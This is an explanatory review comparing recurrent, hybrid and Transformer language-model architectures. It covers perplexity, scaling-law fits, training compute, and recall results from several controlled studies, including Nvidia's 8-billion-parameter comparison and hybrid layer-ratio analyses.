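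At the larger sizes, Michaelov and colleagues found the same order as Gu and Dao, with Mamba best, then Pythia, then RWKV-4. They also found RWKV-4 behind Pythia at about 400 million parameters, a size for which Gu and Dao give no RWKV-4 result. The agreement is useful confirmation because the three researchers had developed none of the models and used different text. But they tested the same released models, so any advantage one family got from its training recipe also affects their results.

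### Five designs with equal training

In 2026, Lahoti and colleagues removed most of these differences by training five designs at four sizes, each on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with the same tokenizer, training procedure and context of about 2,000 tokens. The numbers in brackets in the table show how far each design's loss is below the Transformer's, in nats.

| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3, basic | Mamba-3, multi-input |
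|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 16.89 | 16.76 (0.008) | 16.52 (0.022) | 16.59 (0.018) | 16.46 (0.026) |
| 440 million | 13.03 | 13.00 (0.002) | 13.01 (0.002) | 12.87 (0.012) | 12.72 (0.024) |
| 880 million | 11.42 | 11.35 (0.006) | 11.37 (0.004) | 11.23 (0.017) | 11.11 (0.028) |
| 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.47 (0.004) | 10.45 (0.006) | 10.35 (0.015) | 10.24 (0.026) |

The Transformer has the highest perplexity in every row, but the differences are small. If it kept improving with size at the rate it did between the two largest sizes, the Transformer would need 2 or 3 percent more parameters to match Mamba-2, whose loss is 0.004 nats lower, and nearly a fifth more parameters to match the multi-input Mamba-3, whose loss is 0.026 nats lower.

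Some of these differences may be due to chance. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two training runs with identical settings can differ by up to 0.002 nats. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet lead the Transformer by about that much at 440 million parameters, so those two results are effectively ties. Mamba-3's leads are well above 0.002 nats. The four comparisons in each table row use the same Transformer run, so if that run turned out worse by chance, every recurrent model in the row would look better.

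The recurrent designs rank less consistently across sizes. Gated DeltaNet has lower perplexity than Mamba-2 at the smallest and largest sizes and slightly higher perplexity at the two in between. At 180 million parameters, its perplexity is also lower than that of the basic Mamba-3 (16.52 versus 16.59). Lahoti and colleagues describe the basic Mamba-3 as better than the other designs at every size, which is true of its average accuracy on their question-answering and reasoning tasks but not of its perplexity.

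The multi-input version has the lowest perplexity throughout. Because of its extra arithmetic, though, the comparison is not equal in training compute.

Even a lead of about 0.01 nats may be useful, because a developer can give it up for a smaller memory and faster text generation. Lahoti and colleagues trained further models with 440 million parameters and varied the size of the state, the memory that largely determines how fast a recurrent model generates text. The basic Mamba-3 reached a slightly lower perplexity than Mamba-2 while using a state half as large.

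The models can rank differently when perplexity is measured on a single kind of text. On LAMBADA, the Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.1 and Mamba-2 scored 12.0, so the Transformer led by 0.078 nats, about twenty times the margin by which it trailed on the web pages. Mamba-2 was ahead on LAMBADA at the three smaller sizes. LAMBADA tests the prediction of only one word per passage, so its results fluctuate more, but the Transformer was also much better at retrieving facts from earlier text.

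### How much of the early lead came from the baseline

Mamba-2's log-perplexity was 0.120 nats lower than Pythia's near 1.4 billion parameters, but only 0.004 nats lower than that of Lahoti and colleagues' Transformer at 1.5 billion. Pythia's older recipe may explain the difference, but the two comparisons also differ in text, tokenizer and amount of training, any of which could change the gap.

Mamba-2's developers ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They trained a Transformer++ with 2.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, with the tokenizer that Pythia and Mamba use. They trained Mamba-2 on the same data in the same order, with the same settings. The results fit directly into the row for models of that size:

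| Model | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.73 | 1.907 |
| Mamba | 6.22 | 1.828 |
| Transformer++ | 6.13 | 1.813 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.09 | 1.807 |

At this size, Mamba-2 leads Pythia by 0.100 nats, but Transformer++ leads Pythia by 0.093, so about 93 percent of Mamba-2's apparent advantage comes from the choice of baseline. The first Mamba also leads Pythia but trails Transformer++ by 0.015 nats. This last figure is a little less certain because Mamba was trained in an earlier run, whose settings may have differed.

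The developers also compared Mamba-2 with Transformer++ at 350 million parameters after 7 billion training tokens. Mamba-2 reached a perplexity of 8.60 and Transformer++ 8.68, a gap of 0.009 nats. Together with Lahoti and colleagues' results, that makes six comparisons on two collections of text, at sizes from 180 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Mamba-2 leads in all six, always by less than 0.01 nats. Their agreement is more convincing than any single result, although the group that designed Mamba-2 produced all six.

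Design choices within one architecture can affect perplexity much more than the choice between Mamba-2 and a Transformer. In Mamba-2, all the heads of a layer share one key and one query per token, but each head has its own value. When the developers instead gave each head its own query and had the heads share keys and values, as some Transformers do, perplexity at 360 million parameters rose from 8.73 to 9.33 (0.066 nats), with the same number of parameters and state size. Replacing six of the 64 layers in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with attention lowered its perplexity from 6.09 to 5.95 (0.023 nats), more than three times the gap between the pure Mamba-2 and Transformer models.

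### Results in which the Transformer wins

Siems and colleagues, who are outside the group that developed Mamba, studied Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a variant of Gated DeltaNet. They trained several designs with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text, and measured perplexity on held-out text from that collection and on WikiText.

| Model | Held-out web text | WikiText |
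|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.99 | 24.15 |
| KDA | 17.45 | 25.29 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.29 | 27.18 |
| DeltaProduct | 18.87 | 28.07 |

DeltaProduct is a recurrent design that applies the delta rule more than once per token, here twice. On the held-out web text, the Transformer's loss is 0.017 nats lower than Gated DeltaNet's and 0.030 nats higher than KDA's. On WikiText, the Transformer has a lower perplexity than every recurrent model Siems and colleagues trained on this collection. The best of those models, a variant of KDA, has a perplexity 4.6 percent higher than the Transformer's. The Transformer may do better here because encyclopedia articles repeat names and terms, which attention can look up, but the researchers did not test this.

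Siems and colleagues' result for Gated DeltaNet conflicts with that of Lahoti and colleagues, who found that it matched a Transformer at 440 million parameters and beat it at the other sizes. Siems and colleagues trained on different text and used less than a sixth as many tokens, and either difference could explain the conflict. A change of set-up can therefore be enough to reverse the order of two designs that are within about 0.02 nats of each other.

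KDA's lead over the Transformer on held-out text is more robust. Siems and colleagues repeated the comparison at six sizes from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, after 50 billion training tokens, KDA had a loss of 2.105 nats and Transformer++ had 2.163. This gap of 0.058 nats is more than twice the multi-input Mamba-3's lead over its Transformer.

The gap also depends on which Transformer is used as the baseline. Siems and colleagues trained a second Transformer++ that also normalises its queries and keys. Its loss was 2.137 nats, which narrowed the gap by 44 percent to 0.033 nats. At 47 million parameters, the best Transformer from another team's search over training settings had a loss of 2.7974 nats, the same as KDA's.

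The comparison may put KDA at a disadvantage, because Siems and colleagues used batch sizes and learning rates that the other team had tuned for Transformers in that same search. A recurrent model might do better with settings tuned for it. The remaining lead of 0.033 nats at 1.7 billion parameters is therefore fairly good evidence that a recurrent model can predict ordinary web text better than a modern Transformer of equal size.

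Results from separate teams are much harder to compare, even when the teams follow the same recipe. Siems and colleagues trained a KDA model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and got a perplexity of 15.73 on WikiText. Another team's earlier KDA model, with the same size, data and number of tokens, scored 16.81. The difference is 0.066 nats, larger than any lead in Lahoti and colleagues' table. Siems and colleagues used a newer form of KDA's decay gate, which may explain some of the difference.

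The other team's list also includes a Transformer, which had a perplexity of 19.22 on WikiText, worse than every recurrent model in the list. At 340 million parameters, a Transformer had the best perplexity on the same test, but the two designs differ. The larger one uses attention over a sliding window of recent tokens.

None of these comparisons of equally trained models includes RWKV-7. Siems and colleagues analyse it mathematically but give no perplexity for it. The most similar design they trained is KDA, which also combines the delta rule with a separate decay factor for each channel. KDA's results make it plausible that RWKV-7 would also match or beat an equally trained Transformer on web text. The compression tests that include RWKV-7 can't confirm this, because their models had unequal training.

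## Does the difference change as training compute grows?

The controlled comparisons so far cover models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest language models. A lead of 0.03 nats at one size could grow, persist or reverse with more training compute.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older type of recurrent model, predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as Transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues compared a range of newer designs and found that the best design at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one.

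### What the scaling formula separates

To compare how designs improve, researchers usually fit the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a finite number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Part of E comes from the unpredictability of text, but an architecture that can't learn some pattern at any size would also have a higher E.

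A design can improve on another through its coefficients, A and B, or its exponents, α and β, and the effects differ. As an invented example, suppose a baseline has a data term of 100/D^0.25. Design X has a lower coefficient, 90/D^0.25. Design Y has a higher exponent, 151.4/D^0.27, and equals the baseline at 1 billion tokens. The last two columns show how many tokens X and Y need to match the baseline.

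| Baseline's tokens (invented) | Baseline's data term (nats) | Tokens X needs | Tokens Y needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.56 | 0.66 billion | 1 billion |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 6.6 billion | 8.4 billion |
| 100 billion | 0.18 | 66 billion | 71 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.10 | 656 billion | 600 billion |

X needs 34 percent fewer tokens than the baseline at every scale. Y needs as many as the baseline at first but 40 percent fewer at a trillion tokens, and the gap keeps growing. Y's coefficient is higher than the baseline's even though Y eventually needs fewer tokens, so coefficients can be compared only between designs with the same exponents.

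X's lead shrinks from 0.056 to 0.010 nats down the table because there is less loss left to remove, but its saving in tokens stays the same. A shrinking gap in loss therefore doesn't by itself show that an advantage is disappearing.

The IsoFLOP method, also from the Chinchilla study, finds the model size and number of training tokens that give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and "iso" means equal.) Researchers train models of several sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that every run uses the same compute. The losses form a U when plotted against model size, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. The researchers fit a parabola to the U and take its lowest point as the compute-optimal size. Repeating this for several budgets shows how the best size and number of tokens grow with compute.

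### The xLSTM study

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to Transformers and to xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, and several work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM.

The models in the study alternate feed-forward layers with mLSTM layers. Each head of an mLSTM layer has a matrix as its state:

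S_t = f_t S_(t−1) + i_t v_t k_t^T.

The layer computes the forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t, each a single number per head, from the current token alone, so training can run in parallel. It reads the state with a query and rescales the result. Apart from the rescaling, the layer is close to Mamba-2.

The study covers 672 training runs, 380 of xLSTM and 292 of a Transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 2. The models have 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web pages, with a context length of 8,192 tokens. The runs used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations. Beck and colleagues count the operations exactly rather than using the 6ND approximation, which leaves out the computation for attention.

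In one part of the study, models of fixed sizes were trained on between 22 and 2,200 tokens per parameter. The low end is about the compute-optimal ratio according to Chinchilla. Developers often train far beyond that ratio (overtraining) because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger model of similar quality. At every compute budget covered by these runs, the best xLSTM model had a lower loss than the best Transformer.

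Beck and colleagues fitted a version of the loss formula with one more exponent, γ, which made it match the data better:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

The fit for xLSTM gives α = 0.73, β = 0.67 and γ = 0.24, with ln A = 16.22, ln B = 17.31 and E = 1.12 nats. Because γ multiplies both α and β, the effective exponents are much smaller. When model size is the bottleneck, the excess loss falls roughly as N^(−0.175). E is not well determined and varies between 1.07 and 1.20 depending on how much weight the fit gives to outliers.

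Beck and colleagues also made a simpler fit that is more useful for judging the trend. At each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted the loss as a constant times C^(−η), where C is the training compute. At 22 tokens per parameter, η is 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. At the four higher ratios for which they list both, up to 550, the Transformer's exponent is again larger, by 0.001 or 0.002. A difference of 0.003 means that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the Transformer's loss by an additional 0.7 percent, or about 0.017 nats at a loss of 2.5. The differences are small and listed without uncertainties, but all five have the same sign. In this study xLSTM has the lower loss throughout, but the Transformer improves slightly faster as compute grows.

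### Why equal compute favours xLSTM

The IsoFLOP runs help explain the lead. With 10^20 operations, the fitted curves put the best model size at about 0.73 billion parameters for the Transformer and 1.05 billion for xLSTM, each trained on 17 to 18 billion tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the compute-optimal models, the results for both designs fell close to a single line.

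On that line, a Transformer and an xLSTM model of equal size have about the same loss, much as Mamba-2 and the Transformer did in the equal-size comparisons. xLSTM has lower loss at equal compute because the same amount of compute can train a larger xLSTM model. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent operation, which uses less compute and so leaves more for extra layers and greater width.

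Their own estimates suggest that this is about half of the explanation. The table compares compute-optimal models with 1 billion parameters.

| | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 22.8 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 1.78 × 10^20 | 0.90 × 10^20 |
| Operations per parameter and token | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The Transformer needs twice as much compute as xLSTM. It performs 1.43 times as many operations per parameter per token, because of attention, and trains on 1.39 times as many tokens. If the models do have the same loss, xLSTM also learned more from each token, which its lower operation count can't explain.

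### How much depends on the context length and the baseline

Attention takes more compute in longer contexts, so the choice of 8,192 tokens matters. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, attention at that length adds 89 percent to the compute of the study's Transformer with 162 million parameters, 33 percent at 1.4 billion and 17 percent at 6.9 billion. The percentage falls because larger models are wider. If recurrent models' only advantage were needing less compute, it would shrink with model size at any fixed context length.

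Beck and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP runs with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute at all three lengths. Dividing their estimates of the compute needed for an optimal model of each size gives these ratios of Transformer to xLSTM:

| Model size | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
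| 8 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The ratio falls with size at 8,192 tokens, as expected from the compute attention uses, but hardly changes at the other two lengths. At 8 billion parameters, it is also lower at 8,192 tokens than at 2,048, which is the opposite of what we would expect, since longer contexts add compute per token only for the Transformer. The fits are evidently too noisy to show whether the saving shrinks. An IsoFLOP curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so small errors in a few losses can greatly change the estimated best model size. The row for 8 billion is also an extrapolation, since the largest budget in these runs was 6 × 10^20 operations.

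In the column for 2,048 tokens, the estimated ratio is 1.8, although a Transformer with 1 billion parameters performs only about 7 percent more operations per parameter and token than xLSTM at that length. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the number of tokens, and little of it comes from recurrence needing fewer operations. It is less certain whether models of equal size also have equal loss in such short contexts, because Beck and colleagues found their shared line with contexts of 8,192 tokens.

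A context of 8,192 tokens is long but realistic for pretraining. *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual pretraining context as 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and reports that linear attention saves a lot of compute only when the context is longer than 8,000 tokens.

The Transformer baseline is open to more doubt. Beck and colleagues trained both designs with a recipe derived from their earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model. In the overtraining runs, they list two learning rates for xLSTM and one for the Transformer at three of the four largest sizes. The Transformer follows a 2023 design without the normalised queries and keys that lowered the loss in Siems and colleagues' experiments. Limiting attention to recent tokens in some layers, as the Olmo 3 Transformer does, would reduce the compute needed for long contexts.

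The compute-optimal size of Beck and colleagues' Transformers grows with training compute C as C^0.575, close to the exponent of 0.571 that an independent study had found. These baseline Transformers therefore scaled normally, although a better training recipe might still have lowered their loss at every compute budget.

### Three designs under the same recipe

Merrill and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to a Transformer based on Olmo 3, a pure Gated DeltaNet (GDN) model, and a hybrid with three GDN layers for every attention layer. They trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. They averaged the loss over 11 collections of held-out text, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

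They needed only one long run per size. At five points, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, they lowered the learning rate to zero and measured the loss, as if training had ended there. This gave 35 measurements per design. To estimate uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples from the measurements and repeated the fit on each. The brackets give the resulting 95 percent intervals.

| Design | E | A | α | B | β |
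|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11–1.87) | 109 (21–449) | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 83 (30–495) | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) |
| Pure GDN | 1.46 (1.16–1.75) | 36 (19–113) | 0.18 (0.14–0.26) | 103 (52–215) | 0.23 (0.19–0.26) |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25–1.72) | 71 (25–145) | 0.23 (0.15–0.27) | 82 (37–220) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) |

The exponents are statistically indistinguishable, but their intervals are wide enough to include differences that would matter a great deal at large scale. The intervals may even be too narrow, because the resampling treats five measurements from the same run as independent when they are not.

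The parameters are hard to estimate precisely because they can compensate for one another. A slightly higher exponent with a higher coefficient fits the same points almost as well. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for all three designs and refitted the other parameters.

| Design | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) | 66.6 (61.9–69.4) | 94.9 (89.3–101.4) |
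| Pure GDN | 1.61 (1.59–1.62) | 62.4 (60.5–64.8) | 90.8 (87.4–93.3) |
| Hybrid | 1.58 (1.56–1.59) | 65.1 (62.8–67.3) | 83.7 (79.9–87.0) |

(Their body text gives slightly different values of E and A for this fit, but the same B.) The hybrid's data coefficient is clearly lower than the Transformer's, at 83.7 compared with 94.9, and Merrill and colleagues treat this as their most reliable result. They connect it to a theory that designs that can express more kinds of computation learn more from each token. If nothing else differed, the hybrid would match the Transformer's data term with about 1.8 times fewer tokens at every scale.

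But E also differs, in the Transformer's favour. With these values, the formula puts the hybrid 0.025 nats ahead at 1 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, and level with the Transformer at 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens. But on the same 11 collections, the finished 7-billion-parameter hybrid had a loss of 2.14 and the Transformer 2.17. So the version of the formula that isolates a data advantage predicts the large models' gap badly. The fit with free exponents predicted both losses to within 0.3 percent, but it can't isolate the cause of the gap.

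### Where the pure recurrent model landed

The fits with free exponents also give the lowest loss each design should reach for a given budget. Brackets show 95 percent intervals for the difference from the Transformer, and negative numbers mean the other design has lower loss.

| Compute (operations) | Transformer | Hybrid | Pure GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 (−0.19 to −0.05) | 3.53 (−0.10 to +0.01) |
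| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 (−0.10 to −0.04) | 2.76 (−0.04 to +0.01) |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 (−0.11 to +0.01) | 2.49 (−0.07 to +0.04) |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 (−0.14 to +0.06) | 2.27 (−0.10 to +0.08) |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.12 (−0.17 to +0.11) | 2.10 (−0.14 to +0.12) |

The pure GDN model lies between the other two at small budgets. By 10^23 operations its central estimate is the best of the three, but the interval runs from a large lead to a large deficit, and that budget is more than a hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The fit with fixed exponents instead predicts that pure GDN falls behind the Transformer as compute grows. In that fit, pure GDN has the highest E, with an interval that does not overlap the Transformer's, so it would be about level with the Transformer at 1 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens and 0.025 nats behind at 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion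 tokens.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's saving in training tokens will rise from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. These figures compare how many tokens models of each size need to reach a fixed loss of 2.474 nats, the lowest in the small runs. A 70-billion-parameter Transformer would reach that loss after 9 billion tokens, or about one token for every eight parameters, which is much earlier than anyone would stop training it. The interval for the 1.9-fold saving runs from 0.7 to 5.8. Of the six sizes in the projection, only the one with 3 billion parameters has an interval that excludes 1.0, the value for no saving.

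The measurements show a trend even without a fitted formula. After training the models on 160 tokens per parameter, Merrill and colleagues averaged their bits per byte on texts about mathematics, code and general questions. This test also included a pure Mamba-2 model.

| Nominal size | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Pure GDN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.146 | 1.080 | 1.077 |
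| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.895 | 0.891 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.799 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.669 |

Mamba-2 starts slightly ahead of the Transformer and ends 5 percent behind. Pure GDN stays ahead, but its lead falls from 6.5 percent to 0.7 percent. A lower data coefficient alone would shrink a lead, as with the invented design X, but never reverse it, so Mamba-2 must be worse in some other part of the formula. The Transformer's score improves unusually fast between the last two sizes, and if that one run was lucky, the final row exaggerates the trend. However, Mamba-2 falls behind even though the recurrent models are somewhat larger than the Transformers with the same label.

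### Hybrids and Kimi Delta Attention

Han and colleagues, who developed the Ring-linear models, fitted training loss against compute for a pure softmax Transformer and for hybrids. The hybrids' recurrent layer is linear attention with a fixed decay factor for each head, which is much simpler than GDN. The hybrid with equal numbers of linear and softmax layers still has a lower fitted loss than the Transformer throughout the curve.

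They also varied the ratio of linear to softmax layers and found that seven to one worked well at high compute budgets. They chose that ratio for their model with 104 billion parameters, and four to one for the model with 16 billion. Merrill and colleagues found that seven to one did well in their smallest models, but three to one was better from 600 million parameters upwards. The two studies used different recurrent layers, data and feed-forward networks, so they don't establish a single best ratio.

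The details of the linear layer also affected the loss. Han and colleagues' training loss fell by about 0.04 nats when they spaced the heads' decay factors by a power law instead of evenly. That is more than the 0.03-nat difference between the hybrid and the Transformer at 7 billion parameters in Olmo.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents another hybrid as a direct replacement for full attention. Three quarters of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). A hybrid's scaling curve can't show how KDA scales by itself, because the full-attention layers may compensate for weaknesses in the recurrent KDA layers.

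Siems and colleagues did include KDA without attention in their comparison at six sizes, with contexts of 4,096 tokens. They also tested their own variant, Complex KDA, whose decay factors may be negative, and a hybrid of each with one attention layer in four. They adjusted the width of the feed-forward networks to give every design nearly the same number of parameters. Across the range of sizes, all four designs had a lower loss than the Transformer, both with and without normalised queries and keys in the Transformer.

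Siems and colleagues looked in particular at training with more tokens per parameter. They say the xLSTM study showed the Transformer overtaking xLSTM in heavily overtrained models, but they did not see it overtake KDA. Their small KDA models did lose a little of their advantage at high ratios. Beck and colleagues report that xLSTM is ahead at every compute budget, but they compare only the best model at each budget, which excludes heavily overtrained models. The Transformer could therefore still overtake xLSTM among overtrained models, which would fit the Transformer's slightly higher exponents. This would matter in practice because small models for everyday use are usually overtrained.

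### Where the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is between the results for xLSTM and Mamba-2. Their layers update the state in almost the same way, yet Beck and colleagues find xLSTM ahead of the Transformer up to 7 billion parameters, while Merrill and colleagues find Mamba-2 behind it at 1 billion. Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each study holds equal. Beck and colleagues compare models at equal compute and include the Transformer's attention over 8,192 tokens in that compute. Merrill and colleagues' table compares models of about equal size, and at equal size even the xLSTM results imply that xLSTM and the Transformer perform almost equally. The rest could come from the Transformer baselines, since Merrill and colleagues' Olmo model normalises its queries and keys and Beck and colleagues' Llama-2-style model does not.

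Results for models with the delta rule differ in their trend. Pure GDN's lead over Transformers nearly vanishes by 1 billion parameters, while pure KDA still leads the stronger of two Transformers by 0.033 nats at 1.7 billion. The difference might come from KDA's separate decay factors, from the data, or from parameter counts, which Siems and colleagues matched closely and Merrill and colleagues did not. Nobody has yet fitted scaling laws to GDN, KDA and a Transformer trained with one recipe over a range wide enough to separate their exponents.

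None of these fits gives good evidence that a pure recurrent model improves faster with compute than a Transformer does. The measured exponents are either indistinguishable or slightly better for the Transformer. The hybrids' lead is more consistent. It appears in the studies by Merrill, Han and Siems and their colleagues, across three kinds of recurrent layer.

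## How do large recurrent and hybrid models compare with Transformers?

Training a large model a second time just to change some of its layers is expensive. Nvidia did this at 8 billion parameters in 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI did it at 7 billion in 2026. Their results are the best evidence on whether the patterns seen in small models hold in large ones.

### Nvidia's test at 8 billion parameters

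*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, a 2024 Nvidia study by Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, was the first controlled comparison at this size. They trained a Mamba, a Mamba-2 and a Transformer on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, with the same tokenizer, learning rate and context of 4,096 tokens. They then trained a new Transformer, a new Mamba-2 and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens, leaving out the original Mamba because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2. Dao and Gu, who designed both Mamba models, took part in the study.

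The third column of the table averages five tests of common sense and school science.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Five standard tasks (%) | MMLU, no examples (%) | MMLU, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 | 67.9 | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 | 68.1 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 | 68.6 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 68.1 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
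| Hybrid | 3.5 | 70.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |

MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. The usual test shows the model a question and its lettered options, and counts the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, both Mamba models scored barely above guessing and 17 to 18 points below the Transformer, although they scored slightly higher than it on the other tasks.

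To find out why, Waleffe and colleagues repeated the test without listing the options, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the answers. With no examples in the prompt, Mamba scored 38.3 percent, Mamba-2 37.7 and the Transformer 37.3. The Mamba models had evidently learned the facts about as well as the Transformer. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that attention can easily carry the content of an option to its letter, while a recurrent model needs far more training to learn this.

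The letters are probably only part of the problem, though. In a third format, the prompt still listed the options, but the score covered the full answer choice rather than just its letter. With five examples, Mamba-2 still reached only 30.7 percent, against the Transformer's 46.6, so it seems to have had trouble using the list of options at all.

With 3.5 trillion tokens, the five-example gap shrank from 17.1 points to 1.4. The longer runs also used a higher learning rate and larger batches, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole improvement. Five examples still raised the Transformer's score the most, by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the hybrid and 1.5 for Mamba-2.

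More training did not eliminate Mamba's errors on the phonebook test, in which the model reads a list of random names and numbers, sees two sample questions with answers, and then has to give one person's number. The Transformer was nearly perfect up to its full context of 4,096 tokens. The Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and even after 3.5 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 was unreliable beyond about 1,000. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the state held an approximate copy of the entry. Naming the person before the list helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

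### How a hybrid is laid out

In a hybrid, the recurrent layers keep a running summary of the text and the attention layers look up exact details, with feed-forward layers (MLPs) in between. Nvidia's hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers (43 percent), 4 attention layers (7 percent) and 28 MLPs (50 percent), for a total of 56. Waleffe and colleagues chose these shares by testing small models. At 130 million parameters, the validation loss was lowest when about 8 percent of layers were attention, and tests at 840 million gave similar results. The share of MLPs could be from 30 to 50 percent without raising the loss, and the team chose 50 percent because MLPs train faster.

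Recurrent layers process tokens in order, so their output already carries information about position. Waleffe and colleagues therefore left out rotary position embeddings, which most Transformers use to mark positions by rotating keys and queries. In their 840-million-parameter hybrids, leaving them out made little difference at a context length of 4,096 tokens. After further training at a context length of 16,384, the version without them scored 53.4 percent on standard tasks, compared with 52.6 percent for the better of two versions with them.

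The hybrid needs much less memory for its KV cache. For each token, the 8-billion-parameter Transformer adds 262,144 numbers to its cache, while the hybrid adds 8,192. The hybrid's Mamba-2 states add a fixed 25 million numbers, as many as the Transformer's cache holds after 96 tokens. Recurrence explains only part of the 32-fold difference in cache growth. Having 4 attention layers instead of 32 accounts for a factor of 8, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from grouped-query attention, which a Transformer can use too. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to 8 times as fast in long contexts, and part of that speed-up also comes from grouped-query attention.

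Four attention layers were enough to fix the failure on the phonebook test. The hybrid answered perfectly up to about 5,500 tokens, somewhat beyond its training length, and a version trained further at 128,000 tokens still did so beyond 150,000. On RULER, a set of artificial tests of finding and combining facts in long texts, the 32,000-token hybrid averaged 69.9 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the matching Transformer. Almost half of the gap comes from one of the 13 tests, in which the Transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example and scored 0.35 percent.

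The hybrid did less well on real documents, averaging 44.2 percent on nine long-text tasks against 45.6 for the 32,000-token Transformer. It did worst on questions that draw on several documents, such as HotpotQA, where it scored 41.9 against the Transformer's 48.2. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the recurrent state, since the question comes only at the end. They had also trained both models for longer contexts on unrelated texts joined together, which may have taught the recurrent layers to connect unrelated documents.

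According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models combine recurrent layers with either a few full-attention layers or sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest tokens. Hybrids with sliding-window attention have a fixed total memory, but Waleffe and colleagues note that they lose accuracy once the text is longer than the window. Other hybrids run attention and recurrence side by side within a layer.

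### How much attention is enough?

Nvidia chose its ratio of six recurrent layers per attention layer mainly by comparing loss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suspected that loss was the wrong measure for choosing the ratio. For *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, they trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of recurrent layer and several ratios of recurrent to attention layers, and tested them on general language tasks and recall. The recall figures below are RULER averages for four of the six kinds of layer.

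| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Language tasks (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 47.2 | 25.6 |
| 24 | 47.6 | 33.8 |
| 12 | 47.8 | 34.0 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 47.9 | 39.7 |

The language scores differ by at most 0.8 points, while recall rises by more than half and approaches the Transformer's 42.3 percent. Someone who chose a ratio by the language scores alone could therefore cut attention to one layer in 25 and hardly notice the loss of recall.

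Wang and colleagues conclude that recall levels off at about three to one and recommend ratios between three and six. But they tested no ratio between three to one and a full Transformer, so the levelling-off is partly a guess. The averages also combine designs with very different results. At three to one, Gated DeltaNet reached 43.6 percent, slightly above the Transformer, while gated linear attention, whose decay resembles RWKV-6's, reached 33.2 percent. Another design, HGRN-2, did better at six to one than at three to one.

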